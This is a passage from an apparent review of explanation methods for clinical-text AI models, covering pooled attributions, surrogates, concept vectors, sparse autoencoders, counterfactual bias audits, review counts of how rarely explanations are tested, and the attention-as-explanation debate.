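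The bag-of-words model was a ridge classifier over phrases of up to three words, with rarer phrases weighted more heavily. The other model was a transformer pre-trained on German clinical text. When the care levels were merged into three classes, the transformer had an average F1 score of 80.8 out of 100, compared with 76.1 for the bag-of-words model.

For the transformer, they computed integrated gradients and LRP scores for each phrase and kept only the positive ones. Let W⁺_ijt be the positive score of phrase *j* in text *i* for task *t*, and let n_tj be the number of texts in which that score is above zero. The first way of pooling is an average:

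AVG_tj = Σ_i W⁺_ijt / n_tj

The second adds up the scores and then reduces the total for phrases that matter to many tasks at once:

S_tj = Σ_i W⁺_ijt

p_tj = S_tj / Σ_t S_tj

H_j = −Σ_t p_tj · log p_tj

HW_tj = [1 − (H_j − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] · S_tj

*H* is the entropy, a measure of spread. It is zero when a phrase's scores all belong to one task and highest when they are equal across all seven. H_min and H_max are the smallest and largest values among all phrases. Three invented phrases show how differently the formulas behave, if H_min is zero and H_max is the entropy of an equal spread:

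| Phrase | Texts | Score in each text | Average | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, one task | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Common, one task | 5,000 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1,500 |
| Common, all seven tasks | 5,000 | 0.30 for each task | 0.30 | 0 |

The average ranks the rare phrase first, and it also ranked rare phrases highly in the real data. For cognitive skills, averaged integrated gradients put "panic attacks" and "more complex topic content" near the top, though each occurred only once. Entropy weighting put "patchy" (6,442 occurrences) and "short-term memory patchy" (3,974) near the top. Setting a minimum frequency did not help the average, because phrases that barely met the minimum took the top places.

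One author then judged each method's top 20 phrases for each of the seven tasks, 140 phrases per method. The author marked each phrase as belonging to the module it was listed under, belonging to a different module, or irrelevant.

| Method | Correct | Wrong module | Irrelevant | Mean occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, entropy-weighted | 0.87 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 3,383 |
| LRP, entropy-weighted | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 6,067 |
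| LRP, averaged | 0.83 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Bag-of-words, weight × mean input, entropy-weighted | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 6,429 |
| Bag-of-words, scores per text, entropy-weighted | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 5,050 |
| Bag-of-words, weight × mean input | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 8,801 |
| Bag-of-words, scores per text, averaged | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 757 |

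The best transformer list scored 0.87 and the best bag-of-words list 0.75, a difference of about 17 phrases out of 140. Integrated gradients beat LRP by one or two phrases. With integrated gradients, entropy weighting almost eliminated phrases from the wrong module, which the formula penalises, but it tripled the share of irrelevant phrases.

The deletion test ranked the methods differently. When the researchers deleted the highest-scored tokens from each text, LRP did far better than integrated gradients. They also deleted tokens from 500 texts in the order of the pooled ranking and tracked the model's score for the correct class. In this second test, integrated gradients with entropy weighting did about as well as a random order, although its list had come first in the human rating. Deletion tests whether a ranking is faithful to the model, while the human rating judges whether it is plausible.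 There was only one rater, who was also an author, so it is unclear whether another expert would have sorted the phrases the same way.

The researchers did use the pooled scores to check the questionnaire for gaps. A phrase that mattered for the overall care level but for none of the six modules would have pointed to a gap, and they found no such phrase among the top phrases.

Pooling also takes a lot of computation, because in principle it requires a score for every token of every document (*Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, 2023). Integrated gradients took 14 seconds per sample in *Don't be fooled*. At that rate, explaining one output for each of the 331,794 discharge summaries in MIMIC-IV would take 54 days.

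### A subgroup that the average hides

Suppose a readmission model reads 1,000 notes that mention steroids. In 900 of them, the word raises the predicted risk by 0.10. The other 100 are from patients with asthma, for whom a short course of steroids is routine, and in these notes the word lowers the predicted risk by 0.20.

| Summary of the effect of "steroids" | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
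| Mean of all scores | (900 × 0.10 − 100 × 0.20) / 1,000 | +0.07 |
| Mean size, ignoring the sign | (900 × 0.10 + 100 × 0.20) / 1,000 | 0.11 |
| Mean of positive scores only | (900 × 0.10) / 900 | +0.10 |
| Patients with asthma | (100 × −0.20) / 100 | −0.20 |

The first three figures are correct summaries, but all three would mislead a doctor on an asthma ward. The third is the average that Şerbetci and colleagues used. It discards negative scores, which excludes the patients with asthma and makes the remaining effect look stronger. A hospital checking a model before use should therefore keep the negative scores.

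A histogram of the 1,000 scores would show two separate clusters, revealing that a subgroup exists. To identify the subgroup, someone has to compare the notes in the two clusters, or suspect asthma in advance and calculate that subgroup's average separately.

### Fitting a simple surrogate

A surrogate is a simple model that imitates a complex one, as LIME's linear model does around a single note. A global surrogate *g* learns from the complex model's outputs *f* over notes from the whole population, by minimising

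Σ_i (f(x_i) − g(x_i))²

The usual measure of its fidelity is R², the share of the variation in *f* that *g* reproduces.

The toy pneumonia model from the previous section, f = 0.10 + 0.30 · infiltrate + 0.50 · fever · (1 − no), shows what a good R² can conceal. If all eight possible notes are equally common, the best linear surrogate is

g = 0.225 + 0.30 · infiltrate + 0.25 · fever − 0.25 · no

The surrogate's R² is 0.77, yet its output is wrong by 0.125 on each of the eight notes. For a note containing only "no", it returns −0.025, which cannot be a probability. A small decision tree that splits on the three words would reproduce the model exactly, including how it handles negation. The form of the surrogate therefore determines which behaviour the explanation can show.

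A surrogate's R² also depends on the mix of patients. In a hospital where nearly every mention of fever is a denial, a surrogate could leave fever out and still have a high R². It would then fail for the few patients who have a fever.

The bag-of-words model in the German study learned from the assessors' decisions, not from the transformer's outputs, so it is not a surrogate for the transformer. Its weights are some evidence of how assessors decide, but not of what the transformer does.

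Even a surrogate that matches a black box perfectly may reproduce its shortcuts without exposing them. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes a method for training a readable surrogate built from named concepts. An automated agent names the concepts, which increases the risk because it can give a shortcut a credible clinical name. The paper recommends that people review the names before anyone relies on them for consequential decisions.

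### Testing for concepts that a clinician names

Long word lists are tiring to read. "Furosemide", "oedema" and "BNP" would be three separate entries, although a doctor would recognise heart failure in all of them. Concept-based methods test for the clinical idea, in this case heart failure, rather than for each word.

One kind works on a model that has already been trained. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, adapted it from image recognition to hospital data:

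1. A clinician defines a concept, and the researchers collect records with it and similar records without it.
2. They run the model on both sets and save its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces.
3. They fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations. Its direction, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector *v*.
4. They measure how the output would change if the activations *a* moved slightly in that direction: sensitivity = ∇h(a) · v, where *h* is the rest of the network.

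The cosine similarity between *a* and *v* measures whether the concept is present in a record, and the sensitivity measures whether the model uses it. The two can differ. For example, activations of (3, 4) point in the same direction as a concept vector of (0.6, 0.8), so the similarity is 1, the highest possible value. If the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), the sensitivity is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The model represents the concept clearly, but a small change in it would not change the output. A global explanation averages the sensitivities over many patients, which can hide subgroups, as averaging word scores can.

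Mincu and colleagues applied the method to a model that predicts acute kidney injury 48 hours ahead from hourly measurements and prescriptions, not from notes. One concept was treatment with anti-inflammatory drugs that can harm the kidneys. The comparison patients had also developed kidney injury but had not received these drugs, because otherwise the vector might have captured the injury instead of the drug. The researchers also matched patients on age and length of stay. Anyone who uses the method on notes would have to choose comparison patients just as carefully, or a vector for heart failure might mostly represent old age.

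A concept bottleneck model first estimates named concepts from the input and then predicts the outcome from them alone. *ShifaMind* (2026) uses this design to assign ICD-10 codes to clinical text. One module gathers the evidence for each concept from the note, and the model has to use the resulting concept representation to predict the diagnosis. The rest of the network can only adjust how much each part of that representation counts. The model learns the concepts from weak labels, so a reader has reason to check that each concept matches its name.

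Such models can fail through leakage, when a concept score carries information other than the concept. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy data, with tumour grade as one of its concepts. Suppose the grade score is 0.71 for patients from one hospital and 0.74 for equally severe cases from another, and the final step has learned to use the difference. A clinician who corrects the grade would also change the hidden signal about the hospital, and the recommendation could change for no clinical reason. In ShifaMind, leakage might occur, for example, in the adjustment by the rest of the network.

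### Looking for features with a sparse autoencoder

These concept methods all start from a list of concepts, so they can miss a pattern that nobody thought to include. Sparse autoencoders search for patterns without a list. They address the problem that a single activation often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a network hard to read directly. A common theory is that networks have more features to represent than they have activations, so they store each feature as a combination of many activations.

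A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites a token's activations *x* as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so *f* lists how active each feature is and most of its entries are zero. Training chooses the matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · ‖f‖₁

The first part penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active features. Researchers then collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

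Wu, Wu and Sun (2024), in *Beyond Label Attention*, built such a dictionary for a medical coding model, using 38,427 notes from MIMIC-III. The model's attention weights often highlighted words with no medical meaning, such as "and" for the code for a postoperative wound infection. One of the autoencoder's features, for failed wound healing, was active at that word, presumably because the transformer had mixed in information from the neighbouring words.

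Wu and colleagues linked features to codes by subtracting one feature at a time from a token's activations and recording how far the probability of each code fell. The resulting dictionary lists each feature's words and codes for all patients. They tested it on stop words that the attention weights had highlighted. In 91% of cases, the highlighted code was among the top ten codes of one of the word's strongly active features, compared with 37% for an encoder with random weights.

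People found the features much harder to read than this suggests. For each feature, a physician and a medical scientist in training tried to pick out the one word among five that did not belong to it. They succeeded for 49% of the features from the standard autoencoder and 56% from a variant. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time, but they also succeeded for 44% of the features from the random encoder. Much of the apparent meaning may therefore come from the words themselves, and a study that omits a comparison with a random encoder will overstate how readable its features are. The autoencoder also reconstructs the activations imperfectly, so the dictionary leaves out some of what the model uses.

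*DILA* (2024) builds the dictionary into the coding model. A sparse matrix connects features to codes for the whole population, and the model uses the same matrix to derive the token scores for each note. Because the global and local explanations share a source, they avoid the mismatch between methods that affected Dafrallah and Akhloufi's readmission model.

The clearest use of these features so far is to search for racial bias. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) studied the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, using existing autoencoders for both. The available feature names came from general text and did not suit hospital notes; for example, a feature called "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart valve replacements. Ahsan and Wallace therefore had another language model rename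 the features based on discharge summaries.

They then looked for features that predicted whether a patient's recorded race was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most predictive feature responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. Nobody could have found this association from a single note, because it appears only when comparing the different passages that activate the feature.

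An association inside the model may not affect its answers. To test whether this one did, Ahsan and Wallace artificially increased the feature and asked the models whether the patient in each of 500 hospital-stay summaries might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Increasing a feature for white patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively.

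This experiment shows what the models can do when someone steers them, which may differ from what they do with an ordinary note. When the smaller model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black, and switching the feature off reduced this to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from a hospital summary, both models gave different scores when only the stated race changed. In these tasks, switching off seven or nine race-related features altered the scores by at most 2.9%. A plain instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of five tests. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in complex tasks, information about race may be spread across many features and mixed with clinical ones. Finding a feature for race therefore does not guarantee finding every way race affects the output.

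Two studies from November 2026 are relevant to whether such dictionaries are useful beyond the data that produced them. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders for medical text search on one collection and found that the features remained interpretable on five others. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, used intensive care measurements instead of notes. Each entry in their dictionary specifies which measurements a pattern involves and when it occurs, and a separate component selects the entries that drive a given prediction. Four clinicians rated the entries as plausible, with means of 4.07 to 4.40 on a Likert scale. Plausible entries are easier to review, but the random encoder in the coding study is a reason to compare them with meaningless ones.

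### Changing one descriptor in many notes

A behavioural test changes one detail in a large number of notes, leaves everything else as it was and measures how the model's outputs change. The test needs only inputs and outputs, so a hospital can run it on a commercial model without access to the model's internals.

van Aken, Herrmann and Löser (2021), in *What Do You See in this Patient?*, tested three models that predict diagnoses and death in hospital. They took 9,829 admission notes from MIMIC-III and made several versions of each, which differed only in the patient's age, gender or ethnicity. For each version *i*, they compared the mean predicted probability *p* with the mean over the *N* other versions:

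c_i = p_i − (Σ_j p_j) / N

PubMedBERT, one of the models, predicted a mean risk of death of 0.335 when the patient was described as female, 0.333 as male and 0.326 as transgender. The value for transgender patients is therefore 0.326 minus the mean of the other two, 0.334, which gives −0.008. All three models predicted the lowest risk for this group. The training data contained only seven transgender patients, and van Aken and colleagues suspect that the models learned to associate being transgender with low risk because these patients were young. If so, the models would underestimate the risk for an older transgender patient.

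The three models predicted death almost equally well, with AUCs between 82.6% and 84.3%, but behaved very differently. One model's predictions closely matched the effect of age in the training data. In another, BioBERT, age had no effect until patients were over 90. Some models also predicted a higher risk of heart rhythm disorders at 73 than at 74, which suggests that they treated ages as unrelated words. A doctor could not notice this from one 73-year-old's highlighted note.

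More recent language models show similar differences. Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues (2025), in *DeVisE*, made 166,731 altered versions of 1,001 admission notes from MIMIC-IV and ran them through eight models. Some changes, such as raising the heart rate from 89 to 120, should increase the predicted risk of death. Averaged over the models, the prediction moved in the expected direction for 67% of the changes to vital signs, and for 88% when the note contained only vital signs, age, gender and ethnicity. The other text in a full note probably dilutes the effect of a single number and may contradict the new value.

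Changes to gender and race had smaller effects on average, but for some models they altered the predicted length of stay for up to 23% of patients. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for white, Asian and female patients.

Such changes can come from a model's general sensitivity to wording rather than from race or gender. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and a model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only paraphrased a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They could not distinguish the effect of the gender swap from this general sensitivity to wording.

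Their remedy is to pair every targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. For note *i*, let *d* be the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after an edit. The test is then whether

Δ_i = d(original, targeted edit) − d(original, paraphrase)

is above zero on average. Matching the length matters, because on one question the share of changed answers rose from 6% to 14% as the paraphrases altered more of the text. Yang and colleagues used this test to repeat an earlier study of medical triage, which had reported that models were sensitive to gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant. All five concerned expressive language in the smaller of two models, and none concerned gender.

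The test can still detect effects, as it did with biographies of professors and nurses, where changing a person to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit. This rarely changed the model's answer, so counting changed answers would have made the model look almost unbiased. However, the medical datasets were small, and paraphrasing a clinical text may alter its meaning. The lack of detected effects in the triage study is therefore weak evidence that gender has no effect.

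These results also change how to interpret the older findings. In the tests by van Aken and colleagues, mentioning any ethnicity lowered the predicted risk of death in all three models, compared with notes that mentioned none. At least part of this drop may come from adding a word. Differences between ethnicities are better evidence, since those notes all contain an added word. The same applies to *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), which adds one phrase, such as one saying that the patient needs an interpreter or lacks insurance, to a fixed case description. Comparing the phrases with each other, or with an irrelevant phrase of similar length, would be more informative than comparing each with the original description.

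Behavioural tests do not show where a pattern comes from, and the evidence on this conflicts. Van Aken and colleagues found that differences between genders were about ten times larger in the training data than in the predictions, so the models had weakened them. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined how patient descriptions change the words that a model predicts next to them, and attributed the bias mainly to amplification inside the model. (This ClinicalBERT is a different model from the readmission model of the same name.) Both may be right, because the first study measured predicted diagnoses and the second measured predicted words.

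### From all patients back to one

Suppose one ward's discharge template contains the line "discussed with family", and a readmission model adds 0.04 to the risk whenever the line appears. In a single note, the line would be one faint highlight among dozens, and a doctor would reasonably ignore it. If the same 0.04 appears in nearly all of the ward's 5,000 notes, the model is relying on a systematic shortcut. A developer can confirm this by deleting the line from every note and running the model again.

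Knowing about the shortcut does not show whether the prediction for a particular patient is right. If the hospital flags patients at 0.50, a patient who scores 0.70 would still be flagged without the line, at 0.66, but one who scores 0.52 would drop to 0.48 and no longer be flagged. Yet the first patient may stay well, and the second may return to hospital within a week. A clinician has to look at the patient and the rest of the record to judge either prediction.

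## Which explanations do researchers use, and how often are they tested?

The most detailed literature review of explanation methods for medical text is by Huang and colleagues. In the studies they collected, most explanations concern single outputs, attention weights are the most common method, and very few authors test their explanations. Some of these results depend on how the reviewers classified the methods.

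### The studies from 2018 to 2022

Huang and colleagues searched four databases for work published between January 2018 and December 2022 and found 4,147 records. Restricting these to explanation methods left 234, and removing duplicates left 146. They excluded 36 of these on title and abstract and another 68 on full text, mostly because the paper did not use deep learning or was itself a review, leaving 42 studies.

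Diagnosis was the most common purpose (10 studies), followed by medical coding and decision-making (6 each). The studies cover more than clinical notes and include a detector of false news about COVID-19 and a program that scores requests for proposals. Two studies used two methods each, so the method counts add up to 44.

| Method | Studies | Origin, according to the review | Scope, according to the review |
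|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 11 | Inherently interpretable | Local |
| Feature importance | 8 | Inherently interpretable | Local |
| Knowledge graphs | 5 | Inherently interpretable | Local |
| t-SNE plots | 4 | Post hoc | Local |
| LIME | 3 | Post hoc | Local |
| SHAP | 3 | Post hoc | Local |
| Five other post hoc methods | 5 | Post hoc | Local |
| Five other inherently interpretable methods | 5 | Inherently interpretable | Global |

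Only three of the 42 studies (7%) evaluated their explanations. Two were about medical coding. In one, the developers judged the explanations themselves, and in the other, clinicians did. The third study, on symptoms of depression, introduced a numerical index of explainability.

Outside researchers could seldom evaluate the explanations themselves, because 32 studies used private data and only five shared their code. Only the coding study whose developers judged the explanations combined an evaluation with shared code and public records.

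### How the classification affects the results

Huang and colleagues counted 29 uses of inherently interpretable methods and 15 of post hoc methods, and concluded that the field was moving towards inherent interpretability. This conclusion depends on classifying attention as inherently interpretable, which not all researchers accept. Leaving attention out gives 18 inherently interpretable uses against 15 post hoc, and counting it as post hoc gives 18 against 26. The reported growth is equally uncertain, since attention was the fastest-spreading method in 2021 and 2022.

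The "feature importance" group is doubtful for a different reason. In several of these studies, researchers extracted readable features from the text, such as topics and sentiment in psychiatric notes, and gave them to a neural network. A clinician can understand each feature without knowing how the network combines them. Excluding both this group and attention leaves only 10 uses of inherently interpretable methods, fewer than the 15 post hoc ones.

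The scope labels are also debatable. A t-SNE plot is a two-dimensional map that places words or notes close together if the model represents them similarly. It shows many inputs at once and does not explain any single output, so it fits better as a global explanation. Reclassifying the four t-SNE studies as global would raise the number of studies with a global method from 5 to 9.

The table lists SHAP as local, although Huang and colleagues write elsewhere in the review that it can provide both local and global explanations. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025), a proposed safety framework for the British health service, lists both SHAP and attention as local methods whose results can be combined into global ones. If all three SHAP studies had also summarised their scores over many patients, the number of global studies would rise to 12. Some of the feature-importance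 studies also describe populations, including one that looked for features of speech that distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease in two languages. Counting all eight feature-importance studies as global as well gives 19, because one is already in the t-SNE group.

Even on this generous count, 23 of the 42 studies offer only local explanations. The finding that local methods predominate therefore holds, although their share could be between 55% and 88%. The number of evaluated explanations does not depend on the labels.

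*Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that researchers favour local explanations because individual predictions are easier to inspect and validate. Ease of inspection may well explain the preference, but hardly any of the studies that Huang and colleagues found validated the explanations they displayed.

### How many studies offer an explanation at all

Huang and colleagues included only studies that used an explanation method, so their review cannot show how common such methods are. For *From admission to discharge*, Klug, Beckh and colleagues (2024) started with a wider set of 8,527 papers from computational linguistics conferences and workshops, published between late 2018 and December 2022. Screening left 478 medical papers, 185 of them about patient care in hospitals.

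Only 21 of the reviewed papers (4%) explicitly mentioned explainability or interpretability. The review gives the total as both 478 and 487, but the share rounds to 4% either way. The total includes research on social media posts and other texts not written by clinicians. Even if all 21 papers belonged to the hospital group, they would make up only 11% of it.

Six of the 21 papers that Klug and colleagues reviewed (29%) reported an evaluation, four times the rate that Huang and colleagues found. Three of the six relied on one or two clinicians, and most of the other 15 claimed that their model was more interpretable without measuring it. Klug and colleagues counted any quantitative or qualitative evaluation and looked only at computational linguistics venues, whereas Huang and colleagues looked for dedicated evaluation procedures in a broader literature. With so few papers, a few borderline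 decisions could also change either rate considerably. The two reviews cover almost the same years, so the difference is not a sign of progress.

Explanations are more common in medical coding. *Artificial intelligence for automated ICD-10 coding* (Tangudomkit, Chairat and Chaichulee, 2026) reviews 24 studies published from 2020 to 2025, found by searching seven databases in March 2026 and updating the search in July. Eleven of the studies reported an explanation method, most often attention or extracting a supporting passage.

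The review rated each study on ten criteria worth one point each. A study earned the full point for explainability by reporting any explanation method, whether or not anyone had tested it. The study in eighth place scored 7.92 without an explanation method, and would have scored 8.92 and come first if it had included even an untested attention map. A high score is therefore not evidence that a study's explanations are good.

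Explanations may be even rarer in other areas of medical AI. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review from October 2026, found an explanation method in 16 of 169 studies, most of them without clinical validation. SHAP was the most common method, used in seven studies, and two of those also used LIME.

### How often people take part in the tests

The lowest published estimate comes from *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Smith and colleagues, 2025). Their search across all fields found 18,254 papers containing keywords about explainability. Only 253 of these also contained terms suggesting that people had evaluated the explanations, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, included a human study. The search would have missed studies that described their participants in other words, and many of the papers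 may not have been intended to explain anything to a user. The true rate among papers with that aim is probably higher, but even a rate several times higher would still be low.

Two reviews included only studies that involved people, so they show what such studies were like but not how rare they are. Gambetti and colleagues found 31 evaluations of clinical decision support published after 2017 in leading journals and conferences. More than 80% concerned post hoc methods, and the typical study had fewer than 25 clinicians. Language models were rare in this group. In one example, BERT, an early transformer, supplied clinical context for predictions of kidney disease, and four medical professionals assessed the explanations for 20 typical patients.

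The larger review, *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025), covers 82 user studies, selected from 13,860 records found by searching five databases in May 2024. Most of the systems worked with tables of patient data (35 studies) or images (27). Only four used text. Those four dealt with classifying medical articles, health searches by the public, recommendations for people with chronic pain, and new uses for existing drugs. Going by the review's descriptions, none of the four tested an explanation of a model that reads hospital notes.

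Many of the studies were also small. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which is too few to reliably detect anything but a large effect.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also listed what each study measured. Twenty-nine studies measured trust, 23 measured users' performance on their task, and only one measured whether the explanation was correct about the model's reasoning, which is close to what faithfulness means. This imbalance is partly due to selection, because the review excluded assessments that used only automatic metrics, and some researchers may have tested faithfulness in a separate paper. Still, an explanation that raises trust without being faithful could do harm, and it would look like a success in a study that measured only trust.

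Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar give a more favourable picture in *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*. They found that studies commonly combined technical measures with user assessments. However, their search terms included "user study" and "evaluation study", so the search was bound to find studies with evaluations. They also found few studies that involved patients or examined how explanations fit into clinical work.

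### Whether large language models have changed the picture

The period Huang and colleagues covered ended just as large language models began to spread through medicine. Since then, the form of the explanations has changed more than their scope. In 2025 the scoping review *Large Language Model Architectures in Health Care* found 12 studies on making these models more explainable. They mostly added references to the answers or had the model explain itself in words, and some explanations were for students preparing for medical school. Another five studies looked at the models' inner reasoning. Sim and Chen (2025), in *Critique of impure reason*, noted a surprising lack of research on how medical language models reason, as opposed to how often they are right.

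Collaco, Prabha and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, reviewed agentic systems, in which a model, usually a language model, plans a task in several steps and calls on other software. They searched four databases in November 2025, screened 1,042 records and included nine studies. All nine systems gave text explanations, and most linked the text to retrieved guidelines, articles or database entries. Only two also scored input features or concepts.

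Two of the nine offered global explanations as well as local ones. One, for Alzheimer's disease, summarised SHAP scores over a population. The other derived general rules from groups of past radiology reports.

| Review | What it covers | Studies | Local only | Some global explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Deep learning for medical text, 2018–2022 | 42 | 37 (88%) | 5 |
| Gambetti and colleagues | Human evaluations of clinical decision support | 31 | 29 (94%) | 2 |
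| Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues | User studies in healthcare | 82 | 69 (84%) | 13 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Agentic systems in healthcare | 9 | 7 (78%) | 2 |

Local explanations are the most common type in every row. The lower share among agentic systems means little, because it would rise to 89% if one of the mixed studies had used only local explanations.

The available reviews do not show whether researchers now test explanations more often, because none of the later ones repeats the count by Huang and colleagues for clinical text. Collaco and colleagues report that most of the nine studies they reviewed emphasised performance and did not systematically assess whether the explanations were faithful or whether clinicians understood them. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, published in October 2026, also describes the lack of such tests as a gap, but it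 did not assess explanation quality in the studies it reviewed. Şerbetci and colleagues did run deletion tests on their German care assessments, and Wu and colleagues compared their autoencoder with a random one, but a few careful studies do not show that testing has become more common.

The change in form also makes the older tests less useful. Deleting highlighted words does little to test an explanation that is a paragraph with three citations. Collaco and colleagues propose checking whether the cited evidence and the results from other software contribute to the decision. A simple way to check this would be to remove a cited guideline from the material the system retrieves and see whether the recommendation changes.

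### Why testing is rare

Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of evaluation partly to the lack of ground truth, meaning correct explanations to compare with. Hospital records include the codes that a coder assigned, but seldom show which passages justified them. Even if experts mark those passages, the marks can be used to test only whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it is faithful.

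Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues go further and argue that explanations cannot be evaluated against a ground-truth dataset, because their success depends on the user and the situation. This is a good reason not to use such a dataset to measure usefulness, but a less convincing reason to reject one entirely, since a coder still needs to know whether the highlighted passage supports the code.

The second reason is that clinicians' time is expensive. Gambetti and colleagues distinguish three levels of evaluation: experts carry out real tasks, people carry out simplified tasks, or researchers use a substitute measure without any participants. Each level is cheaper and less realistic than the one before. Lay volunteers make the middle level affordable in many fields, but Gambetti and colleagues advise against relying on them in medicine.

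Creating an expert standard also takes a lot of time. If marking the evidence in a case took as long as coding it, about 30 minutes, two coders would need a combined 1,000 hours to mark 1,000 cases. The marked passages would remain useful for later models, but a study of how clinicians respond to one system may need to be repeated when the system changes.

Privacy also makes explanations harder to test, because a team with private notes may be unable to show them to outside experts, and other researchers cannot check the team's explanations on the same patients. Public records such as MIMIC make this easier, but only five of the 42 studies used them.

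None of these obstacles prevents a basic test of faithfulness. A deletion test needs only the model and some notes, which the developers already have, and it takes no clinician's time. Many papers omit it more because of what authors and reviewers expect than because of these obstacles. Klug and colleagues point out that authors often do not define what an explanation is for, so there is no standard by which it could fail. They also say that reliance on anecdotal evidence is common and a fundamental flaw of the field. A single well-chosen note with sensible words highlighted can look persuasive, but the reader does not see the notes where the highlights made no sense.

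### What hospitals actually use

All these figures describe publications. Of the 24 coding studies that Tangudomkit and colleagues reviewed, 21 were at the research stage and three had reached pilot testing. Collaco and colleagues found no prospective clinical deployment among the nine systems they reviewed. The reviews therefore contain almost no information about the software that hospitals have bought.

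Commercial products may be tested more or less thoroughly than the published systems. A company may have tested its highlighted passages with fifty coders and not published the results, or it may display attention weights that nobody has checked. A count of papers also gives equal weight to a prototype never used in patient care and a method built into a widely used record system. To find out which explanations clinicians see and how many have been tested, researchers would have to survey products and the evidence their makers hold.

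## Do highlighted words show what the model used?

A hospital that buys a model that highlights words in colour needs to know whether the highlighting reflects the model's computation. Researchers first debated this question about attention weights, the most common type of explanation in published studies of medical text. They studied networks that transformers have since largely replaced, but the debate still influences what people accept as evidence that an explanation is faithful to the model.

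### The attention debate

In 2019 many text models were recurrent networks, which read a note word by word and update a running summary at each word. A single attention layer then weighted these summaries and added them up. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* against treating these weights as explanations.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, repeated the experiments on hospital records. Their models used intensive care notes from MIMIC-III to predict readmission, death within a year and 25 conditions seen in acute care. They also used the records of 7,174 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital to predict complications after hip and knee surgery. Attention raised the AUC for readmission from 0.63 to 0.71, about the same as a bag-of-words regression (0.70).

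They compared the attention weights with gradients, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

For the recurrent networks, the mean τ ranged from 0.24 to 0.49, depending on the task. A τ of 0.38, typical for readmission, means that the two rankings put about 69% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. In a simpler network that processes each word separately, τ ranged from 0.55 to 0.89. This difference makes sense because, in a recurrent network, the summary at "fever" already contains information about the "no" before it, so a weight at that position applies to more than the word "fever".

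Jain and colleagues also changed the attention weights without changing the rest of the network. They shuffled each note's weights 100 times, and they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while barely changing the output. The prediction usually stayed the same. For one note, a very different set of weights moved the output only from 0.694 to 0.699. Even weights taken from the bag-of-words regression worked nearly as well, with an AUC of 0.69 for readmission. They concluded that one cannot say a model made a prediction because it attended to certain words.

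Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, examined the premises behind this conclusion.

**Attention should agree with other measures of importance.** Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the evidence that agreement is poor. But gradients, one of those other measures, also have faults, as Jain and colleagues acknowledged, so poor agreement does not show which measure is unfaithful.

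If an explanation must be exclusive, attention weights cannot be the reason for an output that very different weights would also give. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention may provide an explanation without providing the only one. This is a good answer for someone who wants a plausible rationale, but they accepted exclusivity as a reasonable demand from someone who wants to know what the model used.

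The main criticism of Jain and Wallace concerned their finding that different attention weights can give the same output. They had altered the weights separately for each text, although training had fitted the attention layer and the rest of the network to each other. A classifier with two classes reduces hundreds of weights to a single number, so it is easy to find other weights that produce that number. Finding them does not show that any trained model would produce such weights. Jain and Wallace also had not measured how much attention varies between ordinary training runs.

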